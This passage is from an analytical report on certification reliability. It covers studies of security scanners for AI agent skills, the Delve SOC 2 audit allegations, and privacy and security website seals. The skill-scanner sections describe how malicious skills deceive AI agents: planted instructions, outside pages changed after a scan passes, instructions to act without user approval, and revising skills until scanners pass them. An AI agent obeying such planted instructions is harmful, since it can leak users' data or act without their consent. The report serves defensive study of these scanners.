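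To find out which scanner is right, somebody has to judge the skills independently. Xiong and Zhang did this on a small scale. They started with 276 ClawHub skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March 2026, so that reviewers would see what the scanners had seen. They drew 180 of these, and two reviewers with software security experience labelled each one without knowing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The reviewers judged that 69 of the 180 raised a definite concern that a person should look into. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276.

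The language-model scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that concerned the reviewers, while VirusTotal flagged 25.11% and the fixed rules 21.67%. The language-model scanner also flagged about 19% of the skills the reviewers considered fine, compared with 15% for VirusTotal and 5% for the fixed rules.

These rates imply that about 39% of the 276 skills raised a concern. The share was about 23% among skills that passed the language-model scanner and 24% among those that passed all three scanners, so in this small sample, passing the other two as well did not lower it. The concerns included matters such as privacy and money as well as malice, so VirusTotal scored low partly because it looks only for malware.

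Yang and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether scanners can recognise skills built to harm their users. They tested six scanners on seven collections of skills. The abstract gives the total as 1,147 skills, but this seems to be a slip, because the collections add up to 1,477 and so do each scanner's results. Of these, 886 were malicious and 591 benign. Only 243 of the malicious skills came from real registries, and researchers had written the rest as test cases.

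The table gives results for some of the scanners, with the language model each one used. The last column, calculated with the earlier formula, is the number by which a pass multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious.

| Scanner | Type | Registry that uses it | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged | Effect of a pass on the odds of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% | × 0.93 |
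| SkillSpector, Qwen3.6 | Hybrid | ClawHub, skillmd.com | 31.3% | 7.0% | × 0.34 |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | Hybrid | ClawHub, skillmd.com | 5.8% | 22.2% | × 0.07 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | Agent | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% | × 0.15 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | Hybrid | skillmd.com | 4.9% | 17.8% | × 0.06 |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | Agent | None | 7.0% | 6.3% | × 0.07 |

Skill-vetter, which a member of the public wrote and no registry uses, performed best overall. It is itself an agent skill, with instructions that tell a coding agent how to review other skills. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. A scan cost about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6, a model that anyone can download and run. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a scan cost 51 cents, and the scanner flagged 31% of the benign skills while catching only slightly more of the malicious ones. Across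 all the scanners that use a language model, Yang and colleagues found no sign that more expensive scans were more accurate.

Several scanners do well on the last column, so a pass from any of them is about equally informative. They differ much more in how often they flag benign skills. ClawHub's own rules, by contrast, never flagged a benign skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, so a flag from them is strong evidence that a skill is malicious, while a pass is almost no evidence that it is safe.

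These error rates probably understate how often the scanners err on real registries. Yang and colleagues excluded skills that were risky but not malicious and skills whose purpose they could not determine, and such skills are common on real registries. They also found that SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. If 7.7% of those skills are malicious, as Koi counted in February, and SkillSpector flags all of them, it must also flag at least 41% of the rest, almost twice its worst false-positive rate in the test.

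NVIDIA could argue that SkillSpector is not meant to detect malice. Koc and colleagues describe its findings as advice about how much damage a skill could do, "not accusations", and found that a third of the skills ClawScan rated clean had a SkillSpector warning. But the recommendation in SkillSpector's reports is "do not install", and a user who sees it on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore it.

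The warnings may also be poor guides to specific risks. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) looked for instructions that tell an agent to act without its user's approval. SkillSpector flagged 79% to 90% of their test skills, whether or not the skills contained such an instruction. The same language model did considerably better when Sanko and Tian asked it about approval directly.

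Some verdicts also change when a scan is repeated. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner that uses a language model three times on the same skills, with Qwen3.6 as the model. Among skills taken from real registries, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict at least once for 64.3%, SkillSpector for 57.4% and skill-vetter for 33.3%. An author whose skill fails could therefore sometimes get a pass by resubmitting it unchanged.

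Yang and colleagues did not test the three scanners on skills.sh because Gen, Snyk and Socket run them on their own servers, and they wanted scanners whose code they could read. Published code also helps attackers, who can run the same scanner themselves and revise their skill until it passes.

The studies also use different definitions of a bad skill. Yang and colleagues count a skill as bad if someone built it to compromise its user. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, and Koc and colleagues relied on labels from an OpenAI model. A scanner that catches 61% of concerning skills in one study may therefore be as good as one that catches 93% of malicious skills in another.

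### Why scanners make mistakes

Yang and colleagues went through the errors by hand. The largest group of false alarms, 36% of those they examined, involved access to passwords, keys or local files. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, because it sends an access key to the ClawCall service, which issued the key. Almost any skill that works with an online account has to do something similar.

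Another 19% came from code that could be dangerous if an attacker controlled its inputs, but in over half of these cases the inputs came only from the user or the skill itself. Keyword rules caused other errors, such as when one scanner mistook an ordinary function definition for code that runs arbitrary commands. Some false alarms look careless to a human reader. In April 2026, Snyk failed a skill called vercel because it contained secret keys, one of which, "secret_abc123", is almost certainly a placeholder.

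Rule-based scanners miss malicious skills mostly because no rule covers the attack or because the attack is in plain English. Scanners that use a language model found the malicious part but still let the skill through in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across three language models, it detected the harmful instructions but dismissed them because the skill contained no code to carry them out. The ClawHavoc skills worked this way, by asking the user to fetch the harmful program from somewhere else.

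Registries could catch more malicious skills by taking every finding more seriously, but they would also block more benign ones. One rule that Yang and colleagues studied looks for undeclared network use. Blocking every skill it matched would have stopped 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones.

Better instructions to the language model seem more promising. Yang and colleagues added guidance to skill-vetter based on the errors they had found, such as checking whether a sensitive action serves the skill's stated purpose. In one test on new skills with GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9 among 150 benign skills, and misses fell from 11 to 6 among 150 malicious ones. The new skills came from the same collections as those used to find the errors, so part of the gain may not carry over to other skills.

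### What the surrounding project reveals

Most scanners examine a skill on its own. But authors often keep a skill in a GitHub repository alongside the rest of a software project, and those other files may make clear why the skill needs certain powers. For example, a command that deletes files may look alarming in isolation but is normal in a tool for cleaning up disk space.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much the surrounding repository matters when judging a skill. They drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 scanner had rated as a serious risk, and downloaded the repositories for 2,887 of them. A language model compared each skill with the project's description and some of its code, and judged whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The whole test cost about $24.

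If this is right, more than 99% of the flags were false alarms, even though two scanners had agreed on each one. The human check behind that figure was small. Two researchers set out to review 20 of the repositories, found 18 still available, and judged all 18 benign. With a sample that small, the true share of malicious repositories could still be as high as about 15%.

Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also write a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill. The language model received at most three code files from each repository and 100 lines of each, so an attacker could hide malicious code in the rest. The test also excluded ClawHub, where authors upload skills directly without a repository and where the ClawHavoc attack took place. Repository context is probably most useful for clearing skills that a scanner has wrongly flagged.

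### What flags and passes are worth when malice is rare

The value of a flag or a pass to a user depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. Liu and colleagues give the lowest estimate, with 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a registry ran skill-vetter on all 98,380, with the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured.

| | Malicious | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
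| Flagged | 146 | 6,188 | 6,334 |
| Passed | 11 | 92,035 | 92,046 |
| Total | 157 | 98,223 | 98,380 |

Only 146 of the 6,334 skills the scanner flagged are malicious, or about 2.3%. The scanner wrongly flags just 6.3% of sound skills, but there are so many sound skills that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. A pass is much more reliable, since only 11 of the 92,046 skills that passed are malicious. It lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from about 1 in 630 to about 1 in 8,400.

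The flags are useful to a registry. If a person could check each flagged skill in ten minutes, reviewing all 6,334 would take about 1,050 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work, and would remove most of the malicious skills. Unreviewed flags are less useful to users, because 97 or 98 of every 100 warnings would put them off a sound skill. SkillSpector's warnings would be even less reliable. If one skill in 630 is malicious, at most one in about 290 of its "do not install" recommendations concerns a malicious skill.

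The calculation depends on two doubtful numbers. One is the base rate. Liu and colleagues counted only the skills they could confirm as malicious, so the true rate may be higher. Yang and colleagues doubted some of the 157, but if many attacks went undetected, the true rate would still be higher. Koi's February count for ClawHub was much higher, about 1 in 13.

The miss rate is also doubtful, because most of the malicious skills in the main test followed patterns that researchers had designed in advance, and a scanner may do worse on other kinds of attack. Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter on a separate collection of skills that they had not used to study its errors. With Qwen3.6, it missed about 109 of the 154 malicious skills (71%) and flagged about 1.5% of the benign ones. With GPT-5.4, it missed about a third of the malicious skills.

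| Malicious skills before scanning | Malicious skills missed | Sound skills flagged | Flags that are right | Chance of malice after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 630 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 1 in 8,400 |
| 1 in 630 | 71% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1 in 870 |
| 1 in 13 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 55% | 1 in 160 |
| 1 in 13 | 71% | 1.5% | 61% | 1 in 18 |

The chance that a skill that passes the scan is malicious varies by a factor of almost 500 between the first row and the last. In the last row, a pass only reduces the risk from 1 in 13 to 1 in 18, and few people would knowingly give a stranger's program access to their email at those odds. The first row is more plausible for a registry that removes malicious skills promptly, and the last for one under attack by somebody who has studied the scanner. Users see the same green badge in both situations and cannot easily tell which one they are in.

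Flags are much more useful when malicious skills are common. If 1 in 13 skills were malicious, more than half of skill-vetter's flags would be right, so a scanner could be valuable during an attack even if it is mostly a nuisance at other times.

### A scan covers one moment

A skill can also become unsafe after it passes a scan. In June 2026 the security company AIR reported an experiment with a harmless test skill that sent agents to an outside web page for some of their instructions. The page was also harmless at first, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. AIR later changed the page, so agents using the unchanged skill received new instructions. These only told agents to send AIR the user's email address (The Hacker News, 2026), but a real attacker could have asked for much more.

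AIR also published figures for how many agents the skill reached. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes them to AIR alone, and The Hacker News advises scepticism because AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method does not depend on those figures, because the scanners judge only the files an author submits. Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, got malicious skills past scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh, and concluded that an attacker can keep altering a skill until it passes.

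An outsider could sometimes replace a listed skill. The skills.sh installation tool fetches a skill from its author's GitHub account instead of keeping an approved copy. If the author renames the account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and publish a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven repositories with this weakness, and one of those skills had been downloaded 2,032 times. The researchers registered and kept the old account names to prevent misuse. ClawHub largely avoids the problem because it distributes its own copies of skills.

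A registry could guard against such swaps by storing the exact files it scanned and rescanning whenever they change. ClawHub has also proposed a digital signature for each skill that passes, but it had not yet introduced one when Koc and colleagues described its process. Neither measure would have caught AIR's test skill, whose own files never changed. To stop it, a registry would have to follow the links in each skill and keep checking the linked pages, or an agent would have to refuse all instructions from outside pages.

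## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A registry scan covers a skill's files, but a business that lets an AI vendor handle customer data also wants to know how the vendor is run, including who can log in to its systems and whether it keeps backups. In the United States the usual evidence is a SOC 2 report, which the vendor pays for and which only licensed accountants may sign. In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers, writing as DeepDelver (2026), accused the start-up Delve of arranging hundreds of these reports with no real examination behind them. Delve denies the accusation.

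### What the accountant signs

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for accountants in the United States, sets the standards. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a company's controls, the measures it claims to have in place, such as removing a departing employee's access. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report assesses how well the controls are designed on a given date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

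In a SOC 2 report, the audited company describes its own systems and asserts that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the opinion at the front and, in a Type II report, a long list of controls with the test and result for each. A document without an opinion signed by a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) is not a SOC 2 report. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a vendor that put together its own version and passed it off as real.

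A seller pays for its own SOC 2 audit, but the auditor must be independent of the seller in fact and in appearance. Auditors may not make management decisions for a client or argue its case, and they must choose their own tests, gather enough evidence and reach their own conclusions. If a software provider is responsible for part of what the auditor examines, the auditor must be independent of that provider too, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*.

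### Buyers who file the report unread

Chio (2026) writes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that corporate purchasing departments demand a SOC 2 report, and once they have it "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". Similarly, quite a few large customers of DeepDelver's company never looked at its report. This is understandable, since purchasing employees often need only to show that the vendor has a report, because that is what the contract requires, and judging the tests inside it takes expertise. We don't know how many buyers behave this way, and Chio runs a company that sells software for vetting vendors.

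Some buyers learned more from follow-up questions than from the report. They asked DeepDelver's company for its latest risk assessment and the results of its penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The company had run only an automated scan, although its documents claimed a full test. It lost several deals while it tried to fix the problem.

### Platforms that bring the auditor

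Companies preparing for a SOC 2 examination used to send the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance-automation platforms save work by connecting to a company's systems and collecting much of this evidence automatically. Dozens of vendors now sell such tools, some promising results in weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Most vendors are not CPA firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and refer clients to them.

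That arrangement weakens an important reason for auditors to be honest. DeAngelo argues that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by bending the rules for one of them. But if a single platform supplies all those clients, the auditor in effect has one customer. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 a year from each of 300 companies. Giving one of them a bad report might cost the auditor $1,000 if the companies came independently, but $300,000 if a platform sent them all and responds by sending its clients elsewhere. The platform has reason to do so, since it sold those clients a quick and easy route to a report.

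The AICPA's code does not ban referrals, but it treats several common terms as threats to an auditor's independence or objectivity. Examples are heavy reliance on one platform for clients, deadlines set by the platform, and a package price in which the platform decides the audit fee. Advertising a "100% pass rate" may break the rules on misleading promotion even if the platform, not the auditor, makes the claim. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), published three weeks after the Delve allegations, warned that these arrangements can raise "significant threats" to compliance with the code.

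### What DeepDelver alleges

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it later raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. It offered to prepare companies for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international security standard, in days instead of months. In DeepDelver's account of the sales call, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 and soon lowered the price to $13,000, then to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The final offer also included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. That is at most $30 per hour of testing, and DeepDelver says the test never took place.

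According to DeepDelver, Delve's staff also told the company that no client had ever failed an audit. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's process let bad companies through, though an honest platform could also have a very high pass rate if it made clients fix their problems before the audit. Delve's platform allegedly supplied ready-made policies, risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that never happened, and clients only had to accept them. DeepDelver's company accepted many of these documents, knowing that some were false.

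The main evidence came from a leak. In late December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of clients that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver obtained the files, counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, and searched them for particular passages. It also compared the security measures listed on web pages Delve hosted for its clients.

| What DeepDelver compared | Where it was the same |
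|---|---|
| A sentence about scanning devices for threats | 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| A sentence with a grammatical mistake about security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| The auditor's tests and their results | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| Security measures listed on clients' public web pages | 321 of 322 pages |

Chio and others describe 493 of the 494 reports as nearly identical, but 493 is the number of reports that contain one particular sentence. That sentence is part of each company's description of itself and could come from an innocent template. The identical results are more damaging. All 259 Type II reports record that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during its observation period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be less than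 one in 500,000. Another result has the same missing word in every report: "because there no security incidents".

DeepDelver also found draft reports that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems. Someone had apparently tested the spreadsheet by typing "g" in nearly every field, which produced a report on a company called "g" that included an auditor's opinion. One client, Duos Edge, replaced the standard description of its systems with its own detailed one, but its report had the same tests and conclusions as the other clients' reports.

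Lovable, an AI company, also used Delve but had a different auditor. Its report had tests and conclusions specific to Lovable, though DeepDelver says the description still contained Delve's standard text and false claims. If this is accurate, the choice of auditor affected the report even on the same platform.

### Delve's reply

Delve published its *Response to Misleading Claims* the day after the allegations. In it, the company says that it does not conduct audits or issue reports. By its account, its platform collects information and helps clients put controls in place. Auditors review the evidence on a dashboard, clients receive a draft report to edit, and independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. Delve adds that clients can use their own auditor or pick one from its network, whose firms also work with other platforms.

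Delve says the shared wording is normal because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls drawn from published standards, and the report templates come from the auditors. It says the ready-made minutes and policies are starting points that clients must review and correct. Delve also disputes the claim that only 14 of its connections to other software work automatically, and puts the number above 120.

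On 24 March Delve offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests. Its chief executive later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that touches the audit process. Kaushik blamed a "malicious attack", saying that somebody had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and used it for a smear campaign.

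How the files leaked has little bearing on what they contain. Templates can explain why companies have the same controls, and perhaps the same tests, but not why 259 companies got the same results. Delve's better argument is that the leaked files were drafts, which by its own account are written before testing. The question is then whether auditors examined the evidence and changed the conclusions where necessary. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for a few clients, including the payments company Ziina, and found nothing new in the text except a digital signature. This supports the allegation, but the auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, and no side has published them.

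DeepDelver also warrants caution because it is anonymous, had fallen out with Delve, and had an interest in blaming someone else for the false claims it had passed on to customers. The reports it copied are more convincing than its account of motives, because other people can check them.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and departing clients

The AICPA says in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. The notice announces no finding. The AICPA can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy. Two months after the allegations, Chio noted that they "remain unproven", and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on them since.

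Before any ruling, Lovable, the dictation company Wispr Flow and the sales software company 11x announced moves to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, reportedly asked it to leave its programme, though the source, Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, is a vendor's blog and so weaker evidence. Another client, Scape, told customers in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, since a careful company can also receive a rubber-stamped report.

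The free re-audits are poor evidence of how many companies deserved their reports, because clients choose whether to have one and can fix their problems first, and because Delve introduces the auditor and pays for the audit. A random sample of clients, examined by an auditor with no tie to Delve, would be much more informative.

### The link to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software use many companies' AI models through one interface, and millions of developers use it. In March 2026 attackers inserted malware into it that steals passwords and keys. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that the company behind LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance and had used Delve for both. According to Digital Today, LiteLLM then dropped Delve and said it would get certified again through another company.

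The LiteLLM attack also harmed the tool's users. Mercor, a $10 billion start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach caused by the attack (Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Several people whose data Mercor held have sued. At least one suit also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, while another, listed by ComplianceHub, names only Mercor.

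A proper audit might not have prevented the attack. The malware got in through another package that LiteLLM depends on. A SOC 2 examination can cover how a company manages such packages, but it samples past practice and does not inspect each release of the code. A developer who installed LiteLLM because of the badges on its website was judging the software by a statement about the company.

A second case is equally weak evidence. Delve had also handled certifications for Context AI, whose security incident led to a breach at Vercel, the operator of skills.sh (TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*). But Delve claims more than 1,700 customers. If one company in 500 had a newsworthy incident that spring, three or four of Delve's customers would have had one by chance. Showing that Delve's clients were less secure than others would require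 comparing their incident rate with that of similar companies.

### Why it took a leak

A copied report can look good on its own, with a licensed firm's signature, a list of sensible controls and a result for each. A buyer with one report cannot know that 258 other companies got the same results, and because SOC 2 reports are confidential, buyers cannot easily compare them. The clients who know how little work they did have good reason to stay quiet. In Klein and Leffler's model, by contrast, customers share everything they learn about a bad seller.

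People in the trade already suspected copying. In an article published seven weeks before DeepDelver's, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that "you can compare any five of their reports" from some firms and find only the client's logo changed. O'Brien was not referring specifically to Delve. Large companies with hundreds of vendors probably hold enough reports to make this comparison, and could do most of it with a simple text search. DeepDelver found that comparing pages by eye was unreliable, because a longer company name or a bigger logo moves the text around.

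Peer review, the profession's own check, used to miss this as well. Firms in the AICPA's programme have another firm review their work every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025), but a new firm can sign reports before its first review (Lema, *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*). In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, they may select about five files from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, and identical ones count against the firm (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*).

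Comparing several of a firm's reports could greatly raise the chance of exposure in the earlier condition for honesty, without making any single inspection more expensive. Suppose a firm copies half its reports from one template. A reviewer who picks five at random has an 81% chance of getting at least two copies, which is enough to notice the match. A reviewer with only one report cannot find a match. If the firm copies only a fifth of its reports, the chance with five falls to 26%.

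An honest auditor who examines fifty small companies that use the same cloud provider will reasonably run many of the same tests, so reviewers who compare reports should concentrate on details that ought to differ, such as dates, samples and exceptions. But a dishonest firm could have a language model reword each report and invent plausible differences. Reviewers would then need to check the underlying evidence or repeat some of the tests.

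### What a low price can tell a buyer

DeepDelver also asked one of the audit firms that Delve used for a quote, and after some haggling the firm offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together for less than $2,000. In the earlier illustrative model, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 2% chance of exposure, an auditor charging that fee earns more by being honest only if both inspections together cost less than about $550, or five and a half hours' work at $100 an hour. If the chance of exposure were 20%, the auditor could spend nearly 16 hours and still have reason to be honest.

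Sixteen hours might be enough for a ten-person company with one product, if software has already gathered the evidence and the auditor spends the time on judgement. It would not be enough for a hospital supplier. DeepDelver's company spent about four hours, plus two for each employee, on the Delve process, and more than 200 hours when it later did the work properly. These figures count the client's hours, not the auditor's, so they show how much preparation the client skipped but not how long an honest examination must take.

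The case against cheap SOC 2 work in general is thin. Much of it comes from people who sell more expensive audits, including O'Brien and Sean Linton, the partner at the audit firm EisnerAmper who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group. The leaked files concern one platform and a few audit firms, and nobody has published a comparison of cheap and expensive reports from the rest of the market.

Customers usually don't know what a vendor paid for its report, and Delve's price fell by more than half in one negotiation. They can still ask who chose the auditor, what share of the auditor's clients come from one platform, and what evidence supports a few specific controls. The security advisory firm IANS, in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), suggests that companies pick five to ten of their published controls at random and check that the evidence exists. A buyer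 could ask a vendor to do the same, which would take an honest vendor very little time.

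## Website trust seals and payment-card security scans

Website seals are easier to study than confidential SOC 2 reports because anyone can list the sites that carry them. A seal is a small image showing that an outside organisation has approved a site's privacy practices or scanned it for security flaws. Researchers found that one popular privacy seal was more common on bad sites than on good ones, and that security scanners passed shops with serious flaws. Shoppers still seem to have trusted seals.

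### Two privacy seals

In 2006 the best-known privacy seals in the United States were TRUSTe and BBBOnline. TRUSTe had started in 1997 as a non-profit. BBBOnline belonged to the Better Business Bureau, whose local branches track how businesses handle complaints. Both charged the websites they certified.

Edelman wanted to know whether sites with these seals were safer than others, so he needed an independent way to tell which sites were bad. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

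Edelman then compared the ratings with the seals' public member lists, for about 529,000 popular sites listed by a large American internet provider.

| Group of sites | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

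Datamation reported at the time that 874 sites carried TRUSTe's seal, but that figure leaves out 50 bad sites that also carried it. By the same calculation as for skill scanners, TRUSTe's seal multiplied the odds that a site was bad by about 2.2, and BBBOnline's multiplied them by about 0.4. Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine, but users would have done better to treat it as a mild warning than as a reason for trust.

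Edelman checked whether other differences between the sites could explain this. He first controlled for a site's popularity and address type (such as .com or .org). He also compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways and might also be more likely to buy a seal. TRUSTe's members did worse every time, but the gap shrank. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimates imply that bad sites were roughly one and a half times as common among TRUSTe's members as among non-members.

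These checks make it unlikely that popularity or complexity explains the whole result, but they do not control for a site's type of business. Companies that make money from "free" gift offers or advertising software collect a lot of personal data, so they may have more use for a privacy seal than an ordinary shop does. They also tend to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. If such companies sought the seal more often, that would still be adverse selection, but it would not show that TRUSTe broke its own rules. Those rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid bundled advertising software, so a site could earn the seal and still send its users a lot of junk mail.

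Errors in the member list also inflated the result somewhat. According to Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008), TRUSTe said that more than a dozen sites on the list had never been members. Even if 13 of Edelman's 50 bad sites were listed by mistake, about 4% of TRUSTe's members would still have been bad. The 5.4% figure also covers only members popular enough to appear on the internet provider's list. Among all 1,554 members in January 2006, 3.41% were bad.

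TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was bad, compared with 2.19% of 319 sites a year later and 3.41% in 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and applied later ratings to the earlier members, which assumes that sites do not change. The pattern still fits Edelman's idea that weak seals benefit from the reputation of their early members.

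### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded on the day Edelman published the first version of the study. It called its process rigorous and said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and later called the comparison "apples to oranges" in *We Don’t Do SiteAdvisor* (2006).

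The required changes are TRUSTe's best evidence that its reviews did some good, at least for what privacy policies said. The 12% is less impressive because, in a later account of its process reprinted by PogoWasRight, TRUSTe said that the 10% to 15% who failed were companies that did not make the changes it asked for. An applicant willing to rewrite its policy could therefore usually pass. A bad site can rewrite its policy about as easily as a good one, so this kind of review does little to tell them apart.

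Edelman had named four TRUSTe members as examples of bad sites. TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme, a third was listed by mistake, and the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its software for a new kind of certification. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (2006), Edelman pointed out that one of the departed members had held the seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight. Some of the mistaken listings had stayed up for 17 months, and Webhancer still had its seal.

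Edelman counted 3,416 complaints in TRUSTe's own reports since January 2003 and found that none had led TRUSTe to require a change from a member. TRUSTe disagreed, saying that complaints had led to severe sanctions and that it had expelled the marketing company Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had earlier investigated Gratis and cleared it.

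### Why BBBOnline did better

The price of the seals does not explain the difference. Edelman lists maximum fees of $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnline, and both organisations charged the sites they evaluated.

BBBOnline and TRUSTe differed much more in how they reviewed applicants. An applicant to BBBOnline had to join its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and then meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnline's requirements probably also deterred bad sites from applying, since a company with many angry customers could expect to fail, and a company in a hurry would not want to wait in BBBOnline's queue. Edelman's data cannot separate the effect of careful inspection from that of self-selection, though buyers benefit from either.

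BBBOnline's lead over ordinary sites is also uncertain. It had three bad members, when about seven would be typical for a group its size, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman's estimates for BBBOnline are not statistically significant. The estimate for sites with forms or downloads is negative, which contradicts Edelman's text and may be a misprint.

BBBOnline, whose seal was stricter, had issued only 631 certificates by the time of the study, while TRUSTe's seal appeared on more than 2,400 sites, according to Datamation. The Better Business Bureau then closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. It kept its "Reliability" seal, which involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy. Careless certification thus seems to have displaced careful certification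 here, although the slow approval process must also have lost BBBOnline some good applicants.

### Reviews that never happened

The Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to detailed privacy regulation. It later accused two seal companies of claiming to have done checks that they had not done.

TRUSTe promised to recertify its members every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies described it as non-profit. It agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators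 say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total and involved clients on multi-year contracts, mostly two-year ones, whom TRUSTe had reviewed at renewal (Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal* (2014)). Most of these sites therefore got a review every other year. That is much better than no review, but users could not tell which sites had missed one. The settlement payment came to less than $200 per missed review, and TRUSTe charged some clients thousands of dollars a year, so skipping reviews may well have been profitable.

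ControlScan sold a "Verified Secure" seal with a padlock to sites that passed its security scan. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), from 2007 it gave sites that failed the scan a "Registered Member" seal with a prize ribbon instead, which they could display indefinitely without fixing anything. Sites that didn't qualify for its "Privacy Protected" seal because they had not posted a privacy policy could get a "Privacy Reviewed" seal with a shield. All of these seals showed the current date, although ControlScan scanned sites once a week at most and never rechecked some of them.

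ControlScan settled, and the FTC (2010) suspended a $750,000 judgment because the company could not pay it. ControlScan's founder gave up $102,000. Such settlements are not admissions of wrongdoing, but they show that penalties can do only so much to keep auditors honest, because a small company cannot lose more than it has, however many buyers it has misled.

### What the seal scanners missed

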